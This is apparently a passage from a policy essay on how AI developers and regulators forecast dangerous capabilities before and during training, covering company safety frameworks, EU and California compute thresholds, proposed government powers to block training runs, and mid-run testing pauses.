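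Anthropic's threshold for automated research still includes a forecast. The company can cross it by observing "or expect[ing]" AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, double the rate would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If it wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold, there would be no fixed buffer to allow for the mistake, and outsiders might learn of it only from a later Risk Report.

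### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI moved in a similar direction. Under the 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, a forecast alone could trigger safeguards, because the company had to strengthen its security if a model reached High risk "or was forecasted to". The company also planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under the 2025 version, which relies mainly on tests, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development. If OpenAI has not yet worked out adequate safeguards for the Critical level, it must halt further development. If a forecast were too low, the harm would arise after the model became dangerous and before a test revealed it.

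The tests in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework depend on a short-range forecast. The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold set low enough to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. When a model crosses the threshold, the company prepares a response. To set the threshold, testers have to estimate how much the model will improve between rounds, and Anthropic found it could not make this kind of estimate precisely. If testers underestimate the improvement, the alert comes late. In the first version of the framework, in 2024, the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

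These policies partly carry out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no formal penalty for a company that gets an assessment wrong. They specify no method for assessing a model that does not exist yet, so a company can comply with a short qualitative judgement.

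### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is a very crude forecast, with one input and a yes-or-no answer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute and Grok 4 with about 50 times that amount.

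The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP passes that threshold after 2% of its computing, or two days into a 100-day run, and the developer has normally reserved the machines long before then. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore expect developers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run starts. If the estimate shows that the run will meet the threshold, the duty to notify can arise before training begins.

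A developer does not have to stop training when it notifies the Commission. The heavier duties are to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Most of the evidence for the first two comes from testing. A developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it. These provisions can correct the threshold's errors in both directions, but only if someone learns what the model can do.

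California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It covers developers that have started training and intend to use that much compute. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish their assessment of each model when they release it and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The law does not require them to predict what a planned model will do, so it sets no penalty for a wrong prediction. They can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow their published framework.

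An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models, before training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it singled out large and expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Does compute predict danger well enough?

The practical case for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training, when there is no model to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer can calculate compute from its plans, and an auditor can check the figure against chips and electricity use. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

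Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let small models overtake larger ones, and techniques applied after training can add abilities while adding little to total compute. Released models trained with equal compute differ widely in ability, which supports her on this point.

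A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and would no longer trigger the EU's presumption. Meanwhile, more ordinary commercial models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators have more models to examine and less reason to think that any one of them is at the frontier.

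Two months before Hooker's paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. This answers much of Hooker's objection, because false alarms do little harm if they only lead to a test. Missing a dangerous small model is more serious, since nobody will test it. Hooker suggested thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Those would probably track danger better, but a developer could no longer work out its legal position from the training plan alone.

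### What a developer could disclose beforehand

Regulators have occasionally asked for more than a compute figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by asking signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These estimates are close to registered predictions, but they concern dates rather than a particular training run, and companies send them to regulators without having to publish them in full.

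OpenAI's 2023 plan to register performance predictions before training would have been more informative about a single model if it had led to a public register. Other proposals focus on inputs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. Such a disclosure would show outsiders how much effort a company was putting into improving capabilities, but not what its next model would be able to do.

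### A government power to block training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September included a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic proposed its own bill in October, with a power to block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

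On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would cover training as well as release. Stanton (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

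Officials can test a model before its release, but before a training run they would have only a forecast. The October standard of imminent harm would be hard to apply to a model that did not yet exist. Officials would need to know the planned compute, data and post-training, and how the developer's smaller models did on tasks related to the feared harm. They would also need a prediction for the full-size model, with a stated range. Finally, they would need some evidence connecting those tasks to real attacks and the forecasting method's record on earlier runs, both of which barely exist for most dangerous capabilities.

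The decision would be hard even with a fairly good method. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned runs would produce a model too dangerous for its developer's safeguards, and the method flags 80% of those runs and 10% of the others. It would flag four dangerous runs and nine or ten harmless ones, and miss one dangerous run. An agency that blocked every flagged run would stop more than two harmless runs for each dangerous one. An agency that blocked only runs more likely than not to be dangerous would block nothing, because a flagged run has only about a 30% chance of being dangerous. The law would have to specify which of these mistakes is worse, because the term "unacceptable risk" does not.

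Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, supports the power anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland expects contested judgement calls under any procedure, given the state of risk assessment, but thinks government is still better placed than companies to weigh the public's interest. Lifland's colleague Westover is more sceptical of relying on such judgements. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover compares schemes in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, and auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak cases. Westover also concedes that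 such a scheme might pause development for too long.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but the many makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so a high compute threshold could exempt most of these smaller developers. That would bring back the problem Newsom raised, because some safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

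Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, regulations based on the best current practice would be inadequate too.

Some rules would slow development without any forecast of danger. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to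 secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic made this decision before training, but based it on whether the company was ready, not on a published prediction of what the model would do.

Lifland estimates that this delay of at least six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A power to block only pre-training would have the same weakness, since a developer could keep improving an existing model through post-training.

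### Stopping to test during the run

A regulator could instead let a training run begin on condition that the developer pauses at agreed points to test the model. Officials would then have measurements from the model itself, and would only need a forecast of its capabilities up to the next pause. Shevlane and colleagues proposed such tests in 2023, and Anthropic's original policy required them.

The spacing of the stops affects how much of a training run is finished before the first test. If a new run uses five times the compute of the last model tested, with the same algorithms, stopping at every fourfold increase in effective compute puts the first stop 80% of the way through. If the algorithms are also three times as efficient, the run reaches 15 times the effective compute, and the first stop comes about 27% of the way through. A developer could test more often, but that would cost more.

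A half-trained model can also look weaker than it is. It has not had the post-training that brings out many abilities, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model further. Testers can allow for this by putting a saved copy through a shortened version of the remaining stages before testing it, but they would still have to guess how much the full stages would add. The weights also already exist at this point, so someone could steal them while officials are still deciding.

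Some tests, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, also take too long for the developer to pause training until they finish. If training continues during the test, the results apply to an earlier version of the model. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, an eight-week trial that started at the 25% mark would end at the 81% mark, when the model would have received more than three times as much compute as the tested copy.
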